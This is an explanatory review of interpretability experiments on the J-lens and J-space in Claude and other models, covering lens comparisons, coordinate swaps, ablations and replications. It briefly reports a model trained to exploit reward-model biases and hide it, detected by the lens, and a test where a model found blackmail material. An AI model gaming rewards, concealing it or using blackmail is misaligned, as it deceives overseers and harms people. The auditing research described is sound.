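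Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known one-token intermediate that was in neither the input nor the expected output. The tasks included two-hop questions, arithmetic, rhyming and translation. The J-lens recovered the most intermediates on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two-hop questions and word associations. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost none on the rhyme and association prompts, where the next token was a line break or a full stop. On two-hop questions, removing the J-lens vector for an intermediate also changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens vector.

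| Lens | Applied before the unembedding | How researchers obtain it | Best use | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Only the final normalisation | No fitting | A quick look at later layers | Noise and word fragments in earlier layers |
| Tuned lens | A learned matrix and offset, then normalisation | Training to match the final prediction | Predicting the output from any layer | Shows the answer instead of the steps towards it |
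| J-lens | The average Jacobian, then normalisation | Averaging derivatives over texts | Finding intermediate concepts in middle layers | Misses concepts without a one-token name |

Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens and found guesses of frequent words in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that in about the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix does almost nothing. The lens's advantage over the logit lens there comes from its learned offset, which is the same for every input. The two groups studied different models, but this finding strengthens the suspicion that the early guesses come from the lens and not from the model.

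In another test, the researchers examined a model that had learned to exploit biases in the reward models used for training and to hide this. The J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's answers, even to ordinary questions. The J-lens showed neither word in the comparison model, and the logit lens showed neither in the misaligned one. An auditor would want to find such content, though there was no reason for either word to come next in the answer.

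### The J-space

A ranked list can be repetitive. A vector that contains "spider" will also score highly for "spiders" and "Spider", because their J-lens vectors point in similar directions. To get a list of separate ingredients, Gurnee and colleagues approximate the vector as a sum of a few J-lens vectors:

h ≈ a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_k v_k, with every a_i ≥ 0 and k usually at most 25

A search algorithm chooses the tokens and amounts that make the sum as close to h as it can. Once "spider" is in the sum, "spiders" adds little, so the algorithm usually leaves it out.

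Both restrictions are necessary. A vocabulary has more tokens than a residual-stream vector has entries, so without a limit on k, the J-lens vectors could typically reproduce any vector in many different ways. Because no amount can be negative, a word can be present to some degree or absent, but the sum can't include "minus spider".

The *J-space* is the set of all vectors that such sums can produce exactly. Each choice of words defines a cone, and the J-space is the union of all these cones. It isn't a linear subspace, because adding two vectors made from 25 words each may give one that needs 50. The J-space component of h is the point in the J-space closest to h, and the non-J-space component is the remainder. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space component accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the vectors.

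*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) objects that the J-lens depends on the chosen sparsity level, k, and that its decomposition isn't unique. This is a fair criticism of the decomposition. Gurnee and colleagues call the choice of k somewhat arbitrary, and they picked 25 because adding more J-lens vectors typically improved the approximation no more than adding random directions did. The objection doesn't apply to the lens's ranked list of words, because the formula for that list doesn't use k. Claims about which words the lens shows are therefore more secure than claims about exactly what lies inside the J-space.

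### Arithmetic during a copying task

The best demonstration of content that the model isn't about to say is an experiment in which Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while mentally working out 3² − 2. The researchers applied the lens at the token "ook" in "crookedly", where the next token is "edly".

The lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier readable layers, then "nine", then "seven". "Answer" and "equals" appeared alongside them. In the last few layers, the readout changed to "edly". When the instruction was to concentrate on citrus fruits instead, "orange" ranked first at the same token over a range of layers, and "lemon" was sometimes near the top.

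The draft view can't easily explain this, because "nine" is not an early version of "edly" and the sentence contains no numbers. The order also fits the calculation, since 3² has to be computed before the subtraction. The model copied the sentence correctly, so the vector at "ook" must have supported both the copying and the calculation.

Over many trials of this kind, the target concept almost never appeared in the lens when the prompt neither mentioned it nor gave any instruction about it. But in the category and arithmetic tasks, mentioning the target without an instruction to think about it worked nearly as well as the instruction. The readout is therefore weak evidence that the model controls what it holds in mind, as the researchers suggest. It is better evidence that the middle layers can carry the result of a calculation that isn't needed to copy the sentence. Because the calculation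 isn't needed, the experiment can't show that "seven" came from "nine" or that any later layer used either number. Gurnee and colleagues used coordinate swaps on other prompts to test whether the model uses intermediates.

### The layers where the readout makes sense

In a sample of 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives coherent words from about 38% to about 92% of the way through the model. The readout is mostly noise before this range and shows the next token after it.

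Several measurements put the boundaries of the band in similar places. In the early layers, the top tokens in the lens almost never include the word that the model actually predicts. The rate rises slightly where the band begins, increases slowly through it and then jumps in the last few layers. About a third of the way through the model, a few tokens start to stand out more from the rest of the vocabulary. Within the band, the same word also tends to stay on top across neighbouring positions in the text, as one would expect of a topic or a task, while in the last layers the top word changes from token to token.

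Part of the low agreement with the next word is due to the lens, so it is weaker evidence against the draft view than it seems. In the same model, the tuned lens predicts the output better than the J-lens at every depth. The middle-layer vectors therefore contain information about the next word, but the J-lens ranks other things above it. The draft view does not easily explain why those other things are so often relevant intermediate steps.

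All of these measurements depend on the J-lens, so the lower boundary could simply be the point where the lens starts to work. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the boundary in another way. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' token vectors:

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

The token is country B when α is 0 and country A when α is 1. At each early layer, the resulting vector moved smoothly with α along the line between the pure-B and pure-A versions. From about 38% of the model's depth onwards, it stayed close to one end or the other and switched sharply at some value of α. Measuring these positions doesn't involve a lens, so the switch reflects a real change in the model's processing near that depth.

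The earlier layers may still hold intermediate results. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the noise there comes from the model or the method. J_l is a single average matrix that has to summarise everything between layer l and the last layer. For an early layer, that includes nearly the whole network, so one matrix may be too crude. The upper boundary of the band is also unclear. Next-word predictions sometimes appear within the band, and the researchers admit that they have no principled definition of where intermediate content ends and output begins.

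### Content that the lens misses or distorts

The J-lens can only name concepts that are single tokens. It showed "black" in a test where Sonnet 4.5 discovered potential blackmail material, and "phot" on a question whose intermediate step was photosynthesis. A person can often guess the rest, but the lens finds intermediate concepts less often the more tokens they have. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, works around this by looking for the first token of each important word in a name. This is practical, but different names can share a first token. Many models also split numbers such as 22 into one token per digit, although Nanda thinks they probably represent the whole number along one direction.

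Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the method to longer words. They had Claude write passages that end just before a given word, averaged the model's vectors at those points, and adjusted the result to isolate what distinguishes that word from others. This "template lens" could read "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" in full, and its performance held up for intermediates of up to four tokens. But in early layers it sometimes showed the answer instead of the intermediate, as the tuned lens does. This is unsurprising, because it also learns from what usually precedes a word rather than from the effect of a change.

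Even a correct list of words leaves out how the words relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could describe a spider with eight legs or eight spiders without legs. At some positions the top words make no sense, and the researchers haven't measured how often this happens. Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, so he recommends it mainly as a source of hypotheses.

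Token frequency can also bias a lens. Nanda suspects that English tokens have slightly longer unembedding vectors because they are more common, which would make their scores more variable and put them at the top more often. If so, part of the middle layers' apparent preference for English could come from the readout. In GPT-2, the final normalisation adds a constant that raises some tokens' scores regardless of the input, and this boost correlates at 0.66 with the logarithm of a token's frequency. A lens can therefore appear to predict text fairly well by ranking commas and spaces highly.

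### A failed replication on GPT-2

That correlation comes from an independent attempt to reproduce the J-lens on two versions of GPT-2, with 124 and 355 million parameters. The code passed sensible checks; for example, replacing J_l with the identity matrix gave exactly the logit lens. The first test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 new prompts. In the smaller model, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. In early layers it ranked that token in the thousands, while the logit lens typically ranked it in the top 43. In the larger model, the J-lens did better than the logit lens at one of 23 layers, by a single rank.

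Next-token accuracy isn't a fair test of whether the J-lens can find intermediate results, because it counts the lens as wrong for showing "spider" when the right next token is "8". Gurnee and colleagues found the same weakness in Sonnet 4.5, where the J-lens matched the model's next-token distribution less well than even the logit lens through most of the layers. It was still the best of the three lenses at finding intermediate results.

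The second test, which is harder to dismiss, compared the probabilities that the lenses gave to the tokens one to five positions ahead, using vectors from layer 9. The J-lens includes effects on later outputs by design, so it should have had an advantage. In the smaller model, it instead did worse by 8 to 9 nats at every distance, a factor of about 3,000 to 8,000 in probability. In the larger model, the gap was smaller, but it grew from about 5 nats at one position ahead to about 7 at two to five, where the J-lens's expected advantage should have reduced it.

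Even if the J-lens finds words the model is disposed to say if the occasion arises, a gap of this size means that in GPT-2 its scores are a very poor guide to the text that follows. Its formula averages over later outputs, so the scores should retain some information about them. A test limited to distinctive words that appear later would be fairer, because most of the next five tokens in a text are usually words like "of" and "the".

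The averaging may be part of the cause, because a few extreme values may dominate an average that is supposed to capture typical effects. Increasing the replication's sample from 30 texts to 150 hardly changed the results, but leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text improved the J-lens's typical early-layer rank from about 8,300 to about 400. In Sonnet 4.5, leaving out early tokens brought no meaningful improvement. GPT-2's vectors are known to have a few entries with extremely large values, and when the replication kept only the largest 1% of the numbers in J_l, most of what remained traced back to two of those entries. That version beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but only because it gave generic filler for every prompt. Without this filtering, even the best setting lost to the logit lens at every layer.

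Small model size may also contribute. *The Jacobian lens* (2026), a tutorial chapter, reports a partial reproduction on a model with 0.8 billion parameters, but the reproduction covers only readouts and is weak evidence. Nanda's replication of the main claims on Qwen 3.6 27B is much stronger evidence that the method works outside Anthropic's models. GPT-2 is also an unusually favourable case for the logit lens, because it keeps roughly the same format from layer to layer, which leaves less for J_l to correct.

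The replication didn't look for known intermediates or try to change an answer by swapping them, so it leaves open whether GPT-2 has working state that the J-lens could find. Testing that would require questions that GPT-2 answers through an unstated intermediate step, and a model that small may not answer many questions that way.

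## Are intermediate results used to reach the answer?

The J-lens can show "spider" in the middle layers of a model that is about to answer "8", but a readout can't show whether the model relied on "spider" to reach that answer. Gurnee and colleagues therefore replaced the model's representation of "spider" with that of "ant" partway through the computation and checked whether the answer changed to "6", the number of legs an ant has.

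### How a coordinate swap works

The researchers used the J-lens vectors for spider and ant as v_s and v_t in the swap formula, h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c) with c = V⁺h. In the simplest case, the two directions have length one and are at right angles. Let v_s be (1, 0, 0), let v_t be (0, 1, 0), and let the residual-stream vector h be (3, 1, 5). Then c is (3, 1), meaning 3 units of spider and 1 of ant. Exchanging the two amounts gives σ(c) = (1, 3), which differs from c by (−2, 2). Adding that difference along the two directions gives

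h′ = (3, 1, 5) + (−2, 2, 0) = (1, 3, 5)

The third entry, which stands for everything else in the vector, is still 5.

The formula needs the pseudoinverse V⁺ because J-lens vectors for related words often overlap. Suppose v_t is (0.6, 0.8, 0) instead, and h consists of 2 units of v_s, 1 unit of v_t and the same 5 in the third coordinate, so h is (2.6, 0.8, 5). Measuring how far h extends along each direction would give 2.6 and 2.2, because each measurement picks up some of the other concept. V⁺ recovers the true amounts, 2 and 1, and swapping them produces (2.2, 1.6, 5). Swapping 2.6 and 2.2 would move h only 40% as far.

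Unlike in steering, the experimenter doesn't have to choose a strength. The new vector contains as much ant as the old one contained spider, so the later layers receive a plausible amount. The formula can include a multiplier on the change, but this removes the advantage. Doubling the change in the first example gives (−1, 5, 5), which has more ant than the original vector had spider, and a negative amount of spider.

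Gurnee and colleagues made the swap at every token position and over a range of middle layers. With a narrower swap, later layers could recompute the spider from "webs" or copy it from an earlier position. The researchers describe the swap as clamped, which presumably means they held the new amounts fixed from layer to layer, since exchanging the amounts a second time would bring the spider back. But a swap at every position can't show where the model reads the concept, or distinguish cargo at "webs" from working state at "is".

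Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues write in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a comparable experiment in a living brain "remains a dream for neuroscientists".

### From single prompts to fifty questions

The easiest swap to understand is the least informative. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, and it answered "Soccer". When they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" in the middle layers, it answered "Rugby". But J-lens vectors are defined as directions that tend to make a model output particular words, so adding the "Rugby" vector should make "Rugby" more likely whether the middle layers hold working state or a draft of the next word.

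*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) had a similar limitation. It scored how strongly each layer represents the unstated entity in a two-hop question. To check the score, the researchers raised it at a given layer and looked at what the model would write after the description and a comma, where a name could naturally follow (as in "the country that makes champagne, France"). At most of the middle-to-late layers, this made the model more likely to name the entity. The check links the representation to naming the entity, but it doesn't show that the model uses the representation for the second hop.

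In the leg question, swapping the concept "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's top answer from "8" to "6". The swapped concept and the output are different words. If "spider" had been only an early guess at the next word or a by-product, the top answer would have stayed "8".

Gurnee and colleagues also asked, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The model answered 大 ("big"), and the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in its middle layers alongside the Chinese answer. When they swapped the English words for "long" and "longer", the answer became 长 ("long"). Wendler and colleagues' results on Llama-2 had left open whether later layers translate whatever concept they receive. In this prompt, the Chinese output did follow the English concept.

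A simpler explanation, though, is that adding "long" also adds some 长 directly, leaving the later layers less to translate. This would happen if the tokens for the same word in English and another language point in similar directions and differ mainly by a component for the language, as Nanda expects in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. The antonym result comes from a single prompt and doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

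Swaps also redirected a planned rhyme, a decision to repeat or switch a choice, and the subtotals in multi-step arithmetic. The researchers measured how often swaps work on 50 two-hop questions with known intermediates. They replaced each intermediate with a random one from the same category, such as another animal or country, and counted a success only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's top answer. Swaps succeeded on 54% of questions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The gap between Haiku and the two larger models is only eight questions, which could be chance.

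This criterion is demanding because a damaged model would rarely name the capital of a randomly chosen country by chance. Chance successes are more likely when there are few possible answers, as with numbers of legs. The researchers also made the same exchanges with vectors from the logit lens and the tuned lens, and these changed the answer much less often in all three models. The successes therefore depend on exchanging the right directions, not just any two vectors associated with the words.

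The failures are harder to interpret. The model may have reached the answer another way on those questions, or the swap may have been too inaccurate. Nanda points out that a J-lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses, and that such errors matter more when changing a vector than when reading it. An inaccurate swap would leave part of the spider representation in place and add noise.

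Long names are one source of failure. In another set of 112 swaps, 59 of which involved names of more than one token, J-lens swaps worked much less often for the longer names. Swaps with the template lens, which is based on the model's average vector just before a given word, did not work less often for them. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, the model answered "Russian". Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer to "German", and the reverse swap worked on a question about Beethoven. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first tokens of the two names, "tch" and "beeth", produced neither change.

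However, passages that lead up to the name Tchaikovsky are often about Russian music. The template lens corrects for some of this, but its vector for Tchaikovsky may still contain a good deal of "Russian". If so, the swap would partly insert the answer itself.

### Does "spider" already contain "8"?

J-lens vectors could have the same problem. Suppose that the vector for "spider" consists of 0.9 units of a pure spider direction and 0.4 units of the direction for "8", while the vector for "ant" consists of 0.9 units of pure ant and 0.4 of "6". If h contains 5 units of the spider vector and 1 of the ant vector, it also contains some of both answers:

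| | Amount of "8" | Amount of "6" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 5 × 0.4 = 2 | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 |
| After swapping spider and ant | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 | 5 × 0.4 = 2 |

The model may now answer "6" even though no layer has looked up how many legs an ant has.

To test for this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediates with swapping the answers. In the example, exchanging "8" and "6" directly would leave 0.4 units of "8" and 2 of "6", the same amounts that the animal swap left. So if overlap is the whole explanation, the answer swap should start to work at the same depth as the animal swap.

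If later layers instead look up the number from the animal, the animal swap should already work in some layers where the answer swap does almost nothing. In those layers, the answer swap would exchange two amounts that are both close to zero.

The researchers applied both kinds of swap at different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5 and measured how they changed the probability of the new answer. The intermediate swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which would be about ten layers in a 60-layer model.

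This is good evidence against overlap as the general explanation. It also counts against Nanda's "Frenchness" account of the champagne question. If that account were right, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well at any given layer. Nanda considers it unlikely for Claude because swapping the intermediate was significantly more effective than swapping the answer in the middle layers.

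The test's result is a median over the questions on which the intermediate swap succeeded, so overlap could still explain a minority of those successes. The comparison also assumes that, at a given layer, the J-lens vectors for the answers are as accurate as those for the intermediates. If the lens had a poor vector for "8" in the earlier layers, the answer swap would fail there even if the model had already computed the answer. This is plausible for numbers, because number words were the category where swaps worked worst in another of the paper's experiments. Finally, the test can't rule out a separate switch for each animal, because such a switch would also act before the answer appeared.

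### The small part of the vector that matters most

All these swaps use J-lens vectors, so they can't show whether the J-space is special. The model may also represent the spider in other directions, and changing those might work just as well.

To find out, Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of each intermediate without using the lens. For example, they collected prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it. They averaged the model's vectors over these prompts and subtracted the average for all intermediates. The resulting direction represents what the China prompts have in common. Because the questions differ, no single answer, such as Beijing, should contribute much to it.

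They then split this direction, which they call a probe, into two parts. The first, the closest match they could build from 25 J-lens vectors, typically explains only 10–15% of the probe's variance. The second is the remainder, which lies outside the J-space. On 90 two-hop questions, they swapped one intermediate for another, such as China for France, using one part at a time.

| What the researchers swapped | Questions where the answer changed to fit the new intermediate |
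|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two names | 60% |
| Only the J-space part of the probes | 61% |
| Only the remainder | 28% |
| Only the remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The J-space part changed the answer more than twice as often as the remainder, although it is a much smaller part of the probe. It also worked as well as the J-lens vectors. The probes come from averages over prompts, not from derivatives, so the results depend only on how the J-lens divides the probe, not on how it finds its directions.

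Swapping the remainder still changed the answer in 28% of cases. Later layers might use the remainder directly to find the capital of France, or they might first use it to work out that the country is France and write "France" into the J-space, from which still later layers get the capital. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers repeated the swap while holding the J-space amounts for the concept's name and all the tokens in the J-space part of the probe at their values from the original run, so that no layer could write "France" there. The success rate fell to 6% (last row of the table).

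This is what the researchers mean when they write that the J-space *mediates* the model's reasoning. If A affects C by changing B, then B mediates the effect, and holding B fixed removes it. Here A is the remainder, B is the J-space content and C is the answer. Holding the J-space content fixed removed most of the remainder's effect, so most of that effect must normally pass through the J-space. Mediation doesn't imply that the J-space contains everything the model represents about China, or that the information starts out there. By the researchers' measure, most of the representation lies outside the J-space.

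But the 6% probably understates the remainder's own effect. Holding the J-space fixed keeps "China" there at every layer while the rest of the vector contains "France", so the later layers receive conflicting information. The remainder may make Paris more likely without making it the top answer, and the experiment counts only changes in the top answer.

The greater influence of the J-space part is also less surprising given that the J-lens selects directions for their average effect on outputs, so the remainder must include much that has little effect on them. But from that alone we would expect the model to say "France" more often, whereas the experiment counted whether it gave the right answer about France.

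The researchers ran a similar comparison on the task where the model thinks of an item and then names it. They used 16 J-lens vectors, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, and rescaled every change to the same size. Swapping the J-space part brought the replacement into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 88% for the J-lens vectors and 5% for the remainder. When they held the J-space part fixed, the remainder had no effect. The remainder therefore had less effect when the model only had to name a concept than when it had to answer a question about it, even though the naming task had the easier criterion for success. This is possibly because some lookups can use information about China that the model couldn't put into words so directly.

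### The same experiments on Qwen

Anthropic's researchers ran these experiments on Anthropic's own models, so it matters whether other people find the same results in other models. Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model with 64 layers.

They computed the J-lens from 25 texts of 128 tokens, leaving out the first four tokens of each because their vectors were unusually large. They wrote new test questions easy enough for this weaker model. To score a swap, they measured how much it raised the probability of the new correct answer, whereas Gurnee and colleagues counted how often that answer ranked first, so effect sizes are hard to compare between the two models. For comparison, they also swapped the answers, swapped the Chinese words for the intermediates, and tried the logit lens.

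| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping an item before the model names it | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying a text | Moderate success |
| Grouping layers by how similarly they represent the same inputs | Similar groups, but less distinct; the middle layers look like two or three overlapping groups |
| Multilingual questions | Replicated, for both readouts and swaps |
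| Typos | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, but relevant words ranked much higher than others |
| Two-hop questions | Intermediate swaps had a weak effect, and answer swaps did better throughout |
| Planning a rhyme | Did not replicate |
| Arithmetic | Did not replicate |

Nanda counts the word associations as a success. The test accepted only one correct word for each prompt, which made it very hard, and he can't explain the results as just a change to the predicted next word. He thinks the failures on rhyme and arithmetic may be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen's weaker abilities. Both are possible, but until someone finds the effect in Qwen or a similar model, the evidence for those two tasks comes from Claude.

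Nanda concludes that the core claims replicate. The multilingual result is the best support for this in the table, because the team could both read and change an intermediate concept. The two-hop result is less encouraging. Swapping the intermediates seemed to work weakly at first, but when the team compared these swaps with swaps of the answers, they found that the answer swaps "strictly dominate", in Nanda's words.

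The case for working state in Claude relies on a range of layers where swapping the intermediate result works but swapping the answer doesn't yet. The Qwen team found no such advantage for the intermediate result, as one would expect if the vector for France contained part of the vector for Paris. On some of the prompts Nanda examined, the two swaps were about equally effective, as one would expect if a general Frenchness direction leads to both words in parallel.

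Nanda attributes the result to the questions being too easy. Any two-hop question that Qwen can answer without writing out its steps may involve pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors have a simple relationship, which would let the model skip the intermediate result. He proposed this after seeing the result, and the replication didn't test it.

There is some independent support for the idea. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) studied questions of the form

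y = g(f(x))

where, for example, x is the title of a book, f gives its author and g gives the author's year of birth. The models answered some of these questions by way of the intermediate f(x) and others directly. Which method they used depended largely on the geometry of their vocabulary. If roughly the same shift led from the input vector of each x to the unembedding vector of the right answer, the model tended to go straight to the answer.

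A model can therefore hold an intermediate result for one kind of two-hop question and not for another. This makes Nanda's explanation plausible and means that the 70% success rate in Sonnet 4.5 may depend on which questions the researchers chose. It is still unclear whether Qwen uses intermediate results to answer two-hop questions. It may have answered these questions directly, it may have used the intermediates so briefly that the swaps couldn't separate the two steps, or the lens may have found worse directions for the intermediates than for the answers.

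A better test for Qwen would use questions without such a shift and apply both swaps at every layer. Another test would train the model on an invented fact, such as that a fictional chemist comes from Norway, and then ask for the capital of her home country. The model couldn't have learned a direct link between the chemist and Oslo from its original training data. If it answered correctly, and swapping Norway for Peru changed the answer to Lima at layers where swapping Oslo for Lima did nothing, Qwen would be using the intermediate result too.

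## What can a model no longer do when this content is removed?

A coordinate swap replaces one intermediate result with another, so the experimenter has to know which intermediate result the task needs. Ablation only removes content, so experimenters can test many tasks at once. If the J-space holds working state, emptying it should worsen performance on tasks that need an unstated intermediate result, but not on others. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by removing individual directions from the residual stream, which is more selective than removing the attention heads that relay content or skipping whole layers.

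### Removing the ten strongest directions

At each token position, in each layer of a chosen band, the researchers found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the part of the residual-stream vector that lay along them. With those ten vectors as the columns of a matrix V, the operation is

h_new = h − VV⁺h

This is the formula for removing one direction, extended to ten. The model continues from h_new, and the removal is repeated at the next layer in the band. If a layer writes "spider" back into the stream, the next removal can take it out again.

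In the leg question, the ten words might include "8" as well as "spider" and "legs". Removing the vector for "8" could make the model fail whether or not it relied on "spider". The researchers therefore kept the vectors for all tokens that were among the ten most likely next tokens when the model ran normally. They tested light, medium and heavy versions of the removal, which differ in the range of layers, and a control that removed random directions over the medium range.

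Sonnet 4.5 normally answers nearly all of the two-hop questions correctly, but under heavy ablation its accuracy fell to near zero. On ordinary text of the kind used in training, the ablation disturbed next-token predictions much less at most positions. In the researchers' examples of disrupted predictions, the right word depended on something the passage implied without stating, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The ablated model stayed fluent, but its predictions became generic and ignored this context.

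### Fourteen tasks

The researchers then gave the ablated model fourteen tasks. They compared its scores with those of the unmodified Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5.

| Tasks | Effect of the ablation on Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage (SQuAD) | Scores at or near normal, even under heavy ablation |
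| Two-hop questions, analogies, trivia questions (TriviaQA), translation, summarising, decoding a Caesar cipher, writing sonnets | Scores well below those of unmodified Haiku 4.5 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K), answered directly or with written steps | Written steps held up much better than direct answers |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that without the J-space the model can still parse, classify and extract text, but can't infer an abstract picture of the context and generate text from it. The results fit this conclusion, but the tasks the model can still do also differ from those it fails in the form of the answer. In the five it can still do, it chooses among a few options or copies something from the prompt, while in the seven it fails, it mostly has to come up with words that the prompt doesn't contain.

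MMLU and TriviaQA both rely heavily on recalled facts, but only MMLU prints the right answer among the options, and scores fell only on TriviaQA. The ablation may make it harder for the model to produce a word that isn't in the prompt, even when the question needs no intermediate step. Asking the ablated model directly how many legs a spider has would help test this. If it answers "8" but fails when the question says "the animal that spins webs" instead, the failure probably comes from the missing intermediate step.

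The mathematics result is a closer comparison because the problems are the same. A model that answers directly has to keep every subtotal in its internal vectors, while one that writes out its steps can read each subtotal from the text at later positions. This is the researchers' interpretation, and the result is what one would expect if the J-space holds subtotals.

Part of the advantage comes from the design of the ablation, though. The ablation leaves the model's most likely next tokens in place, and "21" is among them when the model is about to write "21" as a step. If the model has to use 21 on the way to 49 without writing it down, "21" may not be among those tokens, and the ablation can remove it. Written steps also break the problem into easier pieces, which would help a model damaged in almost any way.

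### Swapping the language of a passage

Targeted swaps show more precisely which tasks depend on the J-space, because the experimenter can change one fact and compare several uses of it. Gurnee and colleagues took eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. In one example, a question followed a Spanish passage, and they swapped the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" at the question's tokens.

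After the swap, the model identified the language of the Spanish passages as French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and when asked for the currency before the euro, it gave the franc instead of the peseta. But it still continued the passages in fluent Spanish and detected French sentences that the researchers had inserted into the Spanish text. Across the eight passages, the swap changed the answers about the language on essentially every trial and left the other two tasks largely unaffected.

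The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all four kinds of task, so a missing word can't explain why continuing the text was different. Continuing in Spanish must rely on some other information about the passage. That information may still be in the J-space, because the researchers made the swap only at the question tokens. Attention could still reach the unaltered passage, including any "Spanish" in the J-space there.

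### A count that decides where a line ends

A second experiment doesn't have this weakness. Some texts break their lines at a roughly fixed width, as old emails do. To continue such a text correctly, a model has to track how many characters are already on the line. The researchers used eleven such passages and gave the model three tasks: continue the text, state the length of a line, or give the first letter of that number written as a word.

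In one passage, the model reported a length of 46. When the researchers swapped every count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties, at every token position, the model reported 65, which is in the sixties but one short of the expected 66. In the first-letter task, the answer changed from "F" for forty to "S" for sixty. When the model was just continuing the text, the same swap did not move the line break.

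| Task | Numbers in the J-lens | Effect of swapping the count |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text with correct line breaks | Essentially none | The line breaks in the same place |
| State the length of the line | A moderate amount | The stated length follows the swap |
| Give the first letter of the length | The most | The letter follows the swap |

The swap left the line break unchanged, but it could hardly have had an effect. The J-space contained almost no numbers during that task, so the swap exchanged amounts close to zero. It is more important that the model broke its lines correctly on nearly every trial while the lens showed no count.

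The lens can read the line-length count when the model holds it in the J-space. In the line-length experiment, the lens found counts when the question required them, and changing those counts changed the answer. Another experiment gives some reason to doubt how well the lens reads numbers in general, because none of 48 number-word swaps at normal strength produced the right answer.

The best explanation is that the line-break decision uses information about length that lies outside the J-space. This needn't be an exact count, since later layers might receive only a signal that the line is nearly full. The experiment didn't test the explanation directly by changing the representation outside the J-space and checking whether the break moves. Still, a model can't reliably break lines at the right width without some measure of length, and that measure appears in neither the input nor the output.

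In a similar case involving grammar, the model predicted "unacceptable" as the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, but "adjective" didn't appear in the lens. When the question was what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The researchers also trained a probe for tense and removed its J-space component. A past-tense sentence raised the probe's reading by six standard deviations, while the word "past" ranked far down in the lens.

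Conversely, an instruction to imagine that JavaScript code was Python made "python" more prominent in the lens output but barely changed the output of the probe for the code's language. The model seems to keep the property it uses to process the text separate from the name it uses to talk about that property.

Working state therefore need not be in a form that the model can put into words. This limits what we can learn from the J-space about the middle layers as a whole. A vector may be full of intermediate results in another format even when a lens shows no relevant word. Likewise, the tasks that the model could still do after the J-space ablation may depend on working state that the ablation left intact.

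### Damage from the ablation itself

A model can also fail because the ablation gives later layers a vector unlike those they normally receive. The usual control is to remove something else and see whether the model fails as badly. Removing a random direction is a weak control unless the experimenter matches the size of the change, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it usually changes the vector very little.

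Gurnee and colleagues did match the sizes of the changes in a related experiment. They asked models to describe their stream of consciousness and removed the ten strongest J-lens directions in the first third of the J-space band. Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 then wrote in a more mechanical style, with far less language about experience. Equally large changes along other directions left the style near normal. The ablated models could still write stories, which were only slightly worse.

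This is good evidence that the effect depends on which directions the researchers remove. But J-lens vectors have a large average effect on the output, so removing them may do more general damage than an equally large change elsewhere. There were signs of such damage: removing more directions, or removing them at later layers, tended to make the responses incoherent. In Haiku 4.5, the text lost coherence before its style changed at all.

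### Backups and opposition

Backup components cause the opposite problem when they compensate for removed ones. They are hard to find because they can be inactive until something else fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a method for finding them: remove the main components for a task, then measure how much each remaining component's importance increases.

The method recovered the known backup components in a much-studied GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It also worked on eight models from other families. The paper argues on theoretical grounds that measuring single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component irrelevant to the task.

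A normal MMLU score after the J-space ablation therefore shows that Sonnet 4.5 *can* answer multiple-choice questions without its strongest J-space content, but doesn't show that it usually does. Repeating the removal at every layer of the band makes it harder for the model to rebuild the same content there, but later layers or representations outside the J-space could still compensate for the loss.

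*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent compensation may simply come from a later component that stops opposing the removed one. Suppose one component adds 5 points to the score of the right answer, and a later component responds by subtracting 2. The net contribution is 3. If an experimenter removes the first component, the second stops subtracting, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. The 2-point difference can look like the work of a backup, even though no component has taken over what the removed one did.

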